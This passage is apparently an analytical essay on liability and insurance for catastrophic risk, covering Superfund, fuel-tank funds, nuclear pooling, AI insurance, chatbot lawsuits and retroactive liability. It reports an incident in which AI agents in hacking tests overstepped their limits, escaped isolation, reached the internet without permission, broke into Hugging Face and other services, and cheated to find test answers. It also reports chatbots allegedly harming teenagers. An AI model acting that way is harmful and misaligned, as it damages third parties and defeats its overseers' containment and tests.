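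The policies did not mention Superfund, so courts had to decide whether a government-ordered clean-up counted as "damages" and whether a slow leak could be "sudden". They usually interpreted unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it. California's highest court held in 1990 that general liability policies could cover clean-up costs. New Jersey's highest court held in 1993 that insurers could not use the "sudden" clause to avoid paying for gradual, unintended pollution, because they had told state regulators that the clause would only clarify existing cover. But Michigan's highest court ruled in 1991 that "sudden" meant abrupt. The same words could cover a leak in one state but not in another, which helps explain why the insurers in RAND's first Superfund study spent so much of their money on disputes.

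Insurers could not charge more for a policy they had sold in 1965, but they could change the terms of new policies. The standard policy of 1986 dropped the exception that had covered sudden accidents, excluded nearly all pollution and specifically excluded government-ordered clean-ups. Companies that wanted pollution cover had to buy it from specialist insurers, which often covered only claims made during the policy year. This limit protected the insurers from harm that emerged long afterwards and from laws passed decades later.

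Strict liability alone probably did not cause this retreat. CERCLA was also retroactive and made companies pay for one another's waste, and American insurers were cutting back many kinds of liability cover in the mid-1980s, partly because falling interest rates had reduced their investment income. Retroactive liability, together with court rulings that insurers had not anticipated, is the more plausible cause, because both created claims for which insurers had collected no premium. Insurers can price strict liability for future leaks into a new policy, and within about ten years they were doing so for gas stations.

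### Fuel tanks in three states

Most gas stations once kept their fuel in buried tanks of bare steel, which rust and leak. In 1988 the EPA required tank owners to have at least $1 million of coverage for each leak, from either a private insurer or a state fund. Many station owners complained that private insurance was scarce and expensive, so Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds. Owners typically paid such funds about $100 a year for each tank, however old or rusty it was, and fuel taxes paid for most of the rest.

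By the mid-1990s, the state funds that insured fuel tanks against leaks in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and its tank owners had to buy private insurance from July 1995. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) compared the two states to test whether the type of insurance affects the number of leaks.

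Private insurers charged much more for dangerous tanks. In 2004, one large insurer's basic price ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more to buy, but would save its owner over $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, after discounting later savings. The same insurer charged 10 to 20 percent more after a leak. In 1997, one of three insurers studied refused to cover an unprotected steel system from 1975.

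The study covered about 236,000 tanks over 14 years. After Michigan switched, the share of its tank sites with leaks fell by more than 20 percent relative to the two states that kept their funds. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs, mainly because owners closed or replaced bad tanks before they leaked.

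Nearly every owner used a state fund if there was one, because taxpayers covered most of the cost, so the study's result does not come from careful owners choosing private insurance. Federal rules also required owners in all three states to protect old tanks against rust by the end of 1998, so comparing the states removes much of the effect of that deadline. But only Michigan switched, and anything else that changed there around 1995 could have contributed to the result.

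Owners with private insurance might also have kept leaks secret to avoid higher premiums. The researchers doubt this, because owners faced fines of $11,000 a day for not reporting a leak, and buyers normally tested a site before paying for it.

State officials could have refused to pay owners who broke the technical rules. An EPA official told the researchers that they often paid anyway, because owners and legislators had come to see the payments as an entitlement and because withholding money would have delayed the clean-up. A private insurer has less reason to be lenient. The study compares two kinds of insurance, not strict liability with negligence, but it is good evidence that how an insurer sets prices can change the number of accidents.

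### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

Ordinary American liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents. Plant operators buy a separate policy from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurers that share the risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires this cover and limits what the industry can owe for one accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the limit helped encourage private investment in nuclear power.

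The act comes close to imposing strict liability for the worst accidents, because operators must waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. The money would come from several layers, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) sets out:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---:|
| Primary insurance | The insurers of the plant that had the accident | $500 million |
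| Pooled payments | All 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same reactors, up to 5 percent more | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress decides should pay | Not fixed |

The nuclear industry therefore owes at most about $16.3 billion. Operators pay into the pool only after an accident whose damages exceed the primary insurance, and they can pay in instalments. In 2018 an operator could owe at most $19 million per reactor per year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018). At that rate, collecting the full amount would have taken more than six years. No accident up to then, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, had cost the public more than the primary insurance could pay, so the pool had never been tested.

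The pool may still have made plants safer. The newsletter writer Reddy argues that the pool gave every operator a financial interest in how carefully the others ran their reactors, and that this was one reason the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to monitor its members. American Nuclear Insurers also sent its own engineers to look for hazards.

This is plausible, but the effect of insurance is hard to separate from that of federal safety rules or of each operator's fear of losing its own reactor. The pooled payments are also the same for every reactor, however safely it is run. An operator can make a payment less likely by preventing accidents at its own plant, but it gets no discount, unlike a gas station that installs a better tank.

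### Price-Anderson as a model for AI

Van der Merwe and colleagues cite the Price-Anderson Act as an example of how legislation can change tort law and require insurance. Weil reads them as suggesting the act as a model for AI and objects, although they do not argue for its cap on liability. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) make a fuller case for a cap in *Catastrophic Liability*. They propose that a federal body certify developers' safety practices, and argue that limiting liability could persuade developers to adopt rigorous standards voluntarily. They accept that a cap does not limit the harm itself.

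Weil objects that a cap makes the public pay for the largest disasters, which are the ones he most wants developers to prevent. He thinks this may be tolerable for nuclear power, because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, even though their rules have nearly stopped the industry from growing. Nobody knows how to make a highly capable AI system safe, so he wants developers to bear the risk of catastrophe themselves or pay an insurer to bear it. In his view, Price-Anderson makes sense for AI only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

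In Ramakrishnan's example of a $200 billion catastrophe, compulsory insurance would make a poorer developer more careful, but a cap on liability would make a richer one less careful. A strictly liable developer with $5 billion to lose chooses the basic safety regime. If a law like Price-Anderson made it buy $16.3 billion of cover, and the insurer's price accurately reflected the risk, it would choose the advanced regime. A developer with $300 billion to lose would choose the comprehensive regime without any such law. If the law also capped its liability at $16.3 billion, it would save money by moving down to the advanced regime.

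Weil's argument is stronger as applied to the leading developers, which have the most money to lose. The cap's one practical advantage is that insurers normally insist on a limit to what they might pay. But a legislature can limit the insurer's obligation without limiting the developer's, so that the developer remains liable for everything above the policy's limit.

### The AI insurance market in 2025 and 2026

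Most general liability policies did not mention AI until recently. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts the standard policy and wrote the 1986 pollution exclusion began offering insurers optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that interest in such exclusions was growing by the summer. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November they were spreading through both general and professional liability policies.

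Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, described a market with no clear standard, in which most insurers' policies still neither included nor excluded AI. If a deployer's chatbot causes an injury, the deployer and its insurer may go to court over what an old policy covers, as manufacturers and their insurers did over Superfund. Insurers also have similar incentives to those they had then. If a court rules that a policy that doesn't mention AI covers it, the victim in that case benefits, but every insurer has a reason to exclude AI from its next policy.

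Specialists are filling some of the gap in coverage. Since 2018, Munich Re, a large German insurer, has covered AI products that perform worse than their makers promised, a narrow risk it can test before setting a price. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes a few specialist insurers and many start-ups competing for business that larger insurers have begun to exclude. Trout now works for one of these start-ups but completed the research before joining. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help the market grow because businesses that cannot insure an AI system may decide not to use it.

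Frontier developers need far more cover than a typical deployer. According to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2025) that October, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though another source told the newspaper the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would be only a fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement that year. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the insurance broker OpenAI had used, told the newspaper that insurers broadly lacked enough capacity to cover companies that build models.

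Developers have therefore started to rely on their own money. *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (Dey, 2025) reports that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, an insurer that is owned by the company it insures and holds money apart from the rest of the business. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover the whole copyright settlement, citing the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Anthropic also disclosed that it had promised to cover some other parties' legal losses without limit.

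The same prospectus warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the warning applied to insurers' expertise as well as their money. Companies have good legal reasons to mention every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so this is weak evidence on its own. Kalinich's comment is better evidence, because a broker earns money by finding cover for customers.

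Anthropic can pay large damages itself. It had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but had also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, so the money may be gone by the time a victim wins a lawsuit. A captive insurer could keep some of it available, but would not give Anthropic an independent opinion about its risks, because Anthropic would control how the captive set its prices.

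### Whether compulsory insurance would price frontier risk well

Weil would require developers to carry insurance in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer could release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it at a price the developer could afford, or if investors provided enough money for the developer to insure itself. This would put a more cautious decision-maker between the developer and the release. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that this could help even if most developers are sensible, because when several companies judge their own models, the one that underestimates the danger most is likely to release first. The threat of a lawsuit will not deter a company that does not expect to cause harm, but an insurer would base that company's premium on the insurer's own estimate of the danger.

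AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* compares this with car insurance, which nearly every American state requires. Car insurers pay for crashes, so they have a reason to fund accurate safety ratings. AI insurers would have a similar reason to find out which models are dangerous. The comparison is convincing for common harms. If developers had to pay whenever a model gave harmful medical advice or deleted a customer's files, insurers would soon have thousands of claims to study, as they did with fuel tanks. They could then give discounts for the safeguards that worked.

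However, car insurers learn from millions of crashes, and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. In Ramakrishnan's example, switching from the advanced regime to the comprehensive one reduces the chance of catastrophe from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent per release. The developer with $5 billion would switch only if the law required about $32.5 billion of cover, twice the whole nuclear industry's limit, and the insurer reduced the premium from about $163 million to about $33 million. But even under the advanced regime, a developer would cause only one catastrophe in 200 releases on average, so the insurer could not work out from its claims record which regime it was using.

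The insurer would have to rely on inspections, tests and expert judgement. If it could not tell the regimes apart this way, it would probably charge the same price for all of them, as the state tank funds did. With no discount for being careful, the developer would go back to the basic regime. But a high flat price would discourage some releases, and an insurer could refuse a developer whose practices were obviously poor. Insurers are therefore more likely to get developers to adopt precautions that experts already agree on than to reward new ones.

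The losses could also occur all at once. If thousands of deployers use one model, a single flaw could injure customers of every deployer on the same day, much like the bad batch of detonators. Spreading the policies among several insurers would help only if those insurers had not all covered the same model. Each deployer's premium might look reasonable by itself even if the combined claims came to more than the insurers could pay.

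Two proposals would bring in more money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers receive interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The money would be available before the disaster, so the insurer's own solvency would matter less. Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) suggests combining compulsory private insurance with a shared industry pool and federal reinsurance, under which the government pays if losses exceed what the insurers and the pool can cover. But bond investors would need the same risk estimates that insurers lack, and a government that charged every developer the same for its guarantee could repeat the tank funds' mistake on a much larger scale.

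*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer owned by the developers it covers. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have developers review one another's incidents and pool their safety research. This proposal deals best with the lack of data, because rival developers know more about frontier models than any outside insurer. It might also be affordable. If five developers formed the pool, each would have to promise $3 billion to match the $15 billion that nuclear operators can owe after an accident.

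However, five developers are much less diverse than 95 reactors. A serious disaster could turn customers and governments against all five, so the four remaining developers might lose much of their income just as their payments came due. Unlike many nuclear operators, the developers also compete with one another, and they might set standards that are easy for themselves but hard for a new company to meet.

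A legislature could reasonably require developers to insure against losses that insurers can already estimate and pay for, and raise the required amount as insurers gain experience. Requiring tens of billions of dollars of cover immediately would work more like a licensing system, because insurers would decide which smaller developers could release a model, even though the insurers would have little evidence about which were dangerous. The richest developers could avoid that check if the law let them insure themselves, as Weil's proposal would. To prevent this, the law could require them to set money aside for victims and have an outside insurer cover part of every loss, which would give the insurer a reason to inspect the model.

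## Lawsuits and incidents involving AI so far

Insurers have little claims history for AI because people only began suing AI companies over serious injuries in about 2024. Most of the cases have settled or are still at an early stage, and no jury seems to have decided one. The cases mainly show what plaintiffs have to prove and how companies defend themselves.

### Garcia and the chatbot as a product

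In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, a start-up whose Character.AI service lets people chat with invented characters. Her son Sewell Setzer had died by suicide that year, aged 14. She alleged that the company had designed its chatbots to make children dependent on them and had done too little to protect him. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had rehired them. According to the Los Angeles Times (2026), Google has said it never helped design or manage Character.AI's models.

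In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas the characters had expressed. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but Conway was not prepared to accept that so early in the case. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

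The case ended before anyone decided those questions. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that Conway's court dismissed it in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four similar cases.

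Garcia had already claimed under strict products liability. Under a broader rule of strict liability, she would not have had to prove that the design was defective, but she would still have had to prove that the chatbot caused the death. That can be difficult, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the causal link to the defendant's conduct. The free-speech defence would also still have been available.

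### Raine and the speed of testing

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT deepened his isolation and that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o, the model he was using. Seven more plaintiffs sued that November, also alleging that OpenAI had rushed the model's testing. The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group involved in those suits, says OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week to release GPT-4o before Google's Gemini.

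OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and argues that it took reasonable care. In its answer to the complaint, the company said that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

To win a negligence claim, the Raines must show that the testing was unreasonably short and that longer testing would have led to a change that would have saved their son. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Longer testing might have revealed this, but only if it had included long conversations, so the Raines will need OpenAI's internal records.

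The claims against OpenAI include both strict liability and negligence, according to the legal news service MLex. California's products liability rules already favour plaintiffs more than those of many states. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), a plaintiff there who shows that a product's design caused an injury can win unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. General strict liability would remove that defence, and the testing schedule would then matter mostly for punitive damages. OpenAI could still argue that ChatGPT did not cause the death, which may be its more important defence.

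The suits against OpenAI are still pending. In June 2026 a California court combined 12 product-liability cases into one proceeding, according to The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that lawyers filed four more that October and expect them to join the combined proceeding.

### The states' suits over safety claims

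Kentucky became the first state to sue over an AI chatbot when it sued Character Technologies in early 2026. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe although it gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In September Florida also asked the court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

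Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states share lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common, but they filed separately, so courts in nine states, including Florida, are now considering many of the same allegations. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. The states say it made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, and collected children's data without proper consent. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's age ratings for its app and what they call an unfulfilled promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Iowa added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users.

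Strict liability for injuries would change these cases very little. The states are mainly enforcing consumer-protection laws, under which the issue is whether OpenAI misled people, not whether it tested its models carefully. These laws may also encourage developers to promise less about safety, which reduces their legal exposure without making their models any safer. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for an injury regardless of what it had promised.

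### Nine days to identify the hacker

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off safeguards that it uses in its public products, but had tried to keep the models off the internet. Some of the AI agents got out anyway and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

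| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | OpenAI begins a security response to an outage that its agents caused; testing later resumes |
| 11 | Agents gain control of a Hugging Face server |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 | OpenAI's monitoring flags suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

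It therefore took nine days to identify the source.

Hugging Face was the main victim. The agents ran commands on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first statement that the agents had also used one account on each of four other services. OpenAI's customers lost no data, but the agents took over one of OpenAI's research clusters.

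On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis. But OpenAI had asked the two groups to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes some of the best evidence on whether OpenAI was careless. In late May an OpenAI team had noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and they let the hacking tests resume.

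The legal duty to report such incidents is narrow. AI laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly cover events that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose two earlier intrusions by its agents, into a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems, until outside researchers found them.

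### Which laws reach the breach

Hugging Face would have a good argument that OpenAI was negligent. OpenAI ran capable hacking models without its usual safeguards, and kept running them after signs that they could escape. OpenAI could reply that it had isolated the models from the internet and that they escaped through a software flaw nobody knew about. That reply is stronger for the first escape than for the one that followed the July outage. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said the agent had not gone rogue, because it had been told to solve a problem and had cheated to do so. If he is right, OpenAI would also find it harder to argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable.

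Damage is the harder element for Hugging Face to establish. It lost private data and the time it spent investigating and repairing its systems, and courts are often reluctant to compensate purely economic losses in negligence cases. Products liability would probably not help either, because OpenAI was running the models itself and had never released the research prototype that did most of the hacking.

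The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, usually requires intent. In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point to a provision that covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They think that disabling a model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to outside networks could count as reckless. But the access itself must still be intentional, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face.

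Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-replicating program had spread through university and military computers. The court held that prosecutors did not have to prove he intended the damage. But Morris had deliberately released the program onto other people's machines, whereas OpenAI was trying to contain its models. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets victims sue for their losses, but it excludes claims for negligent software design, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to show more than carelessness.

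California law may reach further. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the breach. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges OpenAI broke the state's anti-hacking law and that staff caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". LASST also relies on a California statute, in force since January 2026, that prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

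This statute removes one defence but does not impose strict liability. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and LASST still has to prove the knowledge that the hacking law requires. LASST is asking for a court order against further unauthorised access, not for damages. It says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". In November, four other nonprofits sued five AI companies to freeze frontier development altogether (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*).

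Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not have had to prove carelessness, but that is probably the element it could prove most easily. The traditional rule for abnormally dangerous activities would not clearly have covered stolen data, so a new statute would have had to include it. Strict liability also deters developers only if victims are willing to sue, and Hugging Face has chosen not to. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and a company that works closely with AI developers may value the relationship more than the damages.

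### What developers changed afterwards

Developers have made substantial safety changes after suits and incidents. In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT a week after the Raines sued. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI locked away the research model that had done most of the hacking, tightened the isolation of its test systems and used more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning. It also paused one kind of training on new models for two weeks, as The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports.

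The order of events is weak evidence that liability caused these changes. When Character.AI announced its ban, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots the month before, and parents had just testified to the Senate. Any of these could have led to the ban without Garcia's suit. But the suit also generated much of the publicity, so even a perfect record of the company's reasons might not separate the effect of the suit from that of the publicity.

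It is also hard to tell how much a lawsuit influenced OpenAI's parental controls. OpenAI announced them one week after the suit and said the work was already under way. The suit might have made the company finish sooner or announce the plan earlier, but one week is too short for it to have prompted the whole project.

The timing suggests that the lawsuit did not cause OpenAI's security changes after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI introduced stricter controls in July and described its wider programme in August, but LASST did not sue until the end of September. OpenAI's lawyers may have expected a suit, which could have influenced the company. But the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own research systems, which gave it a strong reason to improve security even if nobody could sue.

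After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests, found that its models had entered three outside organisations' systems, and disclosed this publicly. Publicity or professional concern seems a better explanation for this response than a claim against Anthropic, because the breach that prompted the search was another company's. Fear of future liability could still have contributed.

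The evidence that legal risk affects how companies prepare for disputes is more direct. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some chatbot companies had begun changing their policies to prepare for possible investigations. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risk assessment behind every decision to weaken a safeguard, because the record can help rebut a charge of recklessness. This advice might make engineers think harder about the risk, but it might equally improve the records without changing the tests. A strictly liable developer would also have less to gain from following it.

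### Tracing harm to hosted and downloaded models

In the chatbot cases, families usually know which model was involved and can often read the conversations, but it is hard for them to prove that the chatbot's words caused the death. After a hack, the damage may be plain, but the victim may not know whose model was used.

Hugging Face is an unusually capable victim and logged more than 17,000 events during the intrusion, but it could not tell which model was responsible. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* reports that Delangue suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated, but that the confirmation came from OpenAI's own investigation. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not noticed the intrusions, so without Anthropic's records they would have had no reason to sue.

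A developer that hosts a model can often trace an attack to a particular account, and a court can order it to hand over the logs. Porcaro gives the example of Anthropic, which disclosed in November 2025 that state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model to try to compromise American government systems. Such logs usually exist somewhere, but the developer may delete them after a short time, and a victim who does not know which developer to sue cannot ask for them.

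The developer of an open-weight model normally has no such records. An attacker who downloads the weights and runs them on his own machine controls any logs and can delete them. If he rents computing power instead, the provider may know who he is without recording what the model did. Nobody seems to have measured how often victims can identify an open-weight model after an attack, but the Hugging Face investigation suggests that technical traces on the victim's systems may not be enough to identify the model.

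Even if the attacker were found, the victim could still struggle to connect the injury to the developer's model, which even strict liability requires. If the attacker had fine-tuned the model, the developer could argue that the dangerous ability came from those changes. If several other models could have carried out the same attack, the developer could argue that withholding its own would have made no difference.

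Suppose a hosted release of a model would cause $10 million of expected harm, and victims could trace 80 percent of that harm to the model. An open release of the same model would cause $20 million, of which victims could trace 10 percent. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $8 million for the hosted release and $2 million for the open one. A negligence rule would not correct this incentive to choose the more harmful release if the same victims failed to identify the model.

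Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, similarly distinguishes AI agents that have an owner from those that don't. An open-weight agent does have an original developer, but the victim may be unable to identify that developer.

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules for victims who cannot identify the right defendant. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman developed a tumour that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. Around 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not find out which had made her mother's pills. California's highest court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved it had not made those pills.

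Market-share liability fits open-weight models poorly. The companies in *Sindell* had all made the drug from the same formula, so market share was a reasonable measure of the risk each had created. AI models differ greatly in what they can do, and a model that millions of people download to summarise documents may be useless for attacking a water company. A court would need to know how many attackers used each model, and the logs that would have recorded this are missing.

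Strict liability may also discourage developers from volunteering evidence. LASST's complaint quotes OpenAI's account of the breach, and the state attorneys general cite the company's admissions. Under negligence, a developer that admits its model was responsible can still argue that it was careful. Under strict liability, the admission would settle most of the case, so a developer that discovers an intrusion nobody has traced to it would have more reason to stay silent. A legal duty to report smaller incidents and keep logs would weaken that incentive for hosted models and internal tests, but developers would still have no records of what strangers do with downloaded weights.

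## Carrying retroactive and shared liability over to AI

A law passed in 2027 cannot make a developer test a model more carefully in 2025. Retroactive liability can still make companies more careful, because they may come to expect more such laws or may have to repair a danger that still exists when the law passes.

### What a later law can change

Suppose a developer releases a model in 2025, Congress makes frontier developers strictly liable in 2027, and a criminal uses the model to burn out a water company's pumps in 2028. Whether the developer's liability is retroactive depends on how the criminal got the model:

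| How the criminal got the model | Is the liability retroactive? | What the developer could do after 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Through a service that the developer still runs in 2028 | No | Add safeguards, watch for misuse or withdraw the model |
| By downloading the weights from the developer's own page in 2028 | Partly | Take the page down, though other copies would remain |
| From a copy that somebody else downloaded in 2025 | Yes | Warn likely victims and help them defend themselves |

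If the attack had happened in 2026, both the release and the harm would have come before the law, and the developer could do nothing except pay.

A law that covered only conduct after 2027 would give a developer that still runs the service the same reasons to add safeguards as a retroactive law would. Making the law retroactive matters most for old copies of open weights, which the developer can do least about.

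The other possible benefit depends on how likely developers think a retroactive law is. Suppose in 2025 the developer could spend $8 million on precautions that would prevent $50 million of harm, and negligence law would not make it pay for any of that harm. If it sees a 10 percent chance of a retroactive law, the precautions save it only $5 million in expected damages, so it does not take them. If it sees a 20 percent chance, they save it $10 million, so it takes them.

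The 2027 law cannot change the estimate the developer made in 2025. It could raise the estimates companies make later, but by then the law already covers their new releases. The retroactive part would therefore encourage extra care only over dangers the law leaves out, such as a kind of harm nobody had thought of. It could also backfire, because a company that fears unknown future rules might pay its profits out to shareholders before anyone can sue for them.

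Legislators could get more deterrence by giving notice. If they announced in 2026 that any later law would cover releases from the date of the announcement, developers would have a reason to take care while Congress was still debating. Some might rush out a release before the announcement, but they would be tempted to do the same before any new law took effect.

### What the Constitution allows

The US Constitution bans *ex post facto* laws, but since 1798 the Supreme Court has applied that ban only to criminal law. Companies that challenge retroactive civil liability mostly rely on the Due Process Clause, which protects them from arbitrary laws.

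In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), coal operators challenged a federal law that made them compensate miners with black lung disease, including miners who had left the industry before the law passed. The operators objected that their conduct had been legal and that they had not fully known the danger. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that a law is not invalid merely because it upsets settled expectations, but that Congress must be able to justify the retroactive part separately.

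The justices upheld the law as a rational way to spread the cost of the disease to the operators and coal consumers who had profited from the miners' work. They said they would "hesitate" to approve retroactive liability on "any theory of deterrence", because the operators might not have known of the danger or might have relied on the law of the time. The operators also complained that new mining companies would escape the cost, but the justices left that choice to Congress. A retroactive AI law would similarly favour developers that entered the market late.

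A legislature that wants a law to apply retroactively must make that clear. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a 1991 statute that let victims of workplace discrimination claim new kinds of damages. A woman whose case began before the statute passed sought these damages and lost. Under *Landgraf*, judges first check whether Congress expressly stated which events a law covers. If it did not, they ask whether applying the law would "increase a party's liability for past conduct" or impose new duties for completed transactions. If so, they assume the law does not apply retroactively unless Congress clearly intended it to.

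CERCLA does not expressly cover dumping that took place before it was passed. Fiberbond, which other companies accused of sending waste to an Indiana dump in the 1970s, argued after *Landgraf* that it therefore owed nothing. In *The Ninth Ave. Remedial Group v. Fiberbond Corp* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana disagreed. Judge Lozano gave little weight to CERCLA's use of the past tense. But he noted that Congress had expressly limited claims for damage to natural resources to damage after 1980, a limit it would hardly have needed if the whole law applied only to future conduct. Legislators had also said repeatedly that those responsible for existing dumps should pay to clean them up. A federal judge in Alabama reached the opposite conclusion the same year, but an appeals court reversed him in 1997. An AI law could avoid this kind of dispute by stating which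 releases it covers.

Companies have had one notable success. Eastern Enterprises left the coal business in 1965, but a 1992 law made it pay for the health care of more than 1,000 retired miners it had once employed. *CERCLA Retroactive Liability in the Aftermath of Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (Danahy, 2000) puts the potential cost at $100 million. The U.S. Supreme Court (1998) ruled for Eastern, five to four.

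The five disagreed on the reason. Four of them held that the law took Eastern's property without compensation. They stressed that the industry had promised miners lifetime benefits only in the 1970s, in agreements that Eastern never joined. Justice Kennedy thought that the law violated due process and that property was the wrong issue. The four dissenters also applied due process, but thought the law was fair because Eastern had profited from these miners' labour and had helped lead them to expect health care in retirement.

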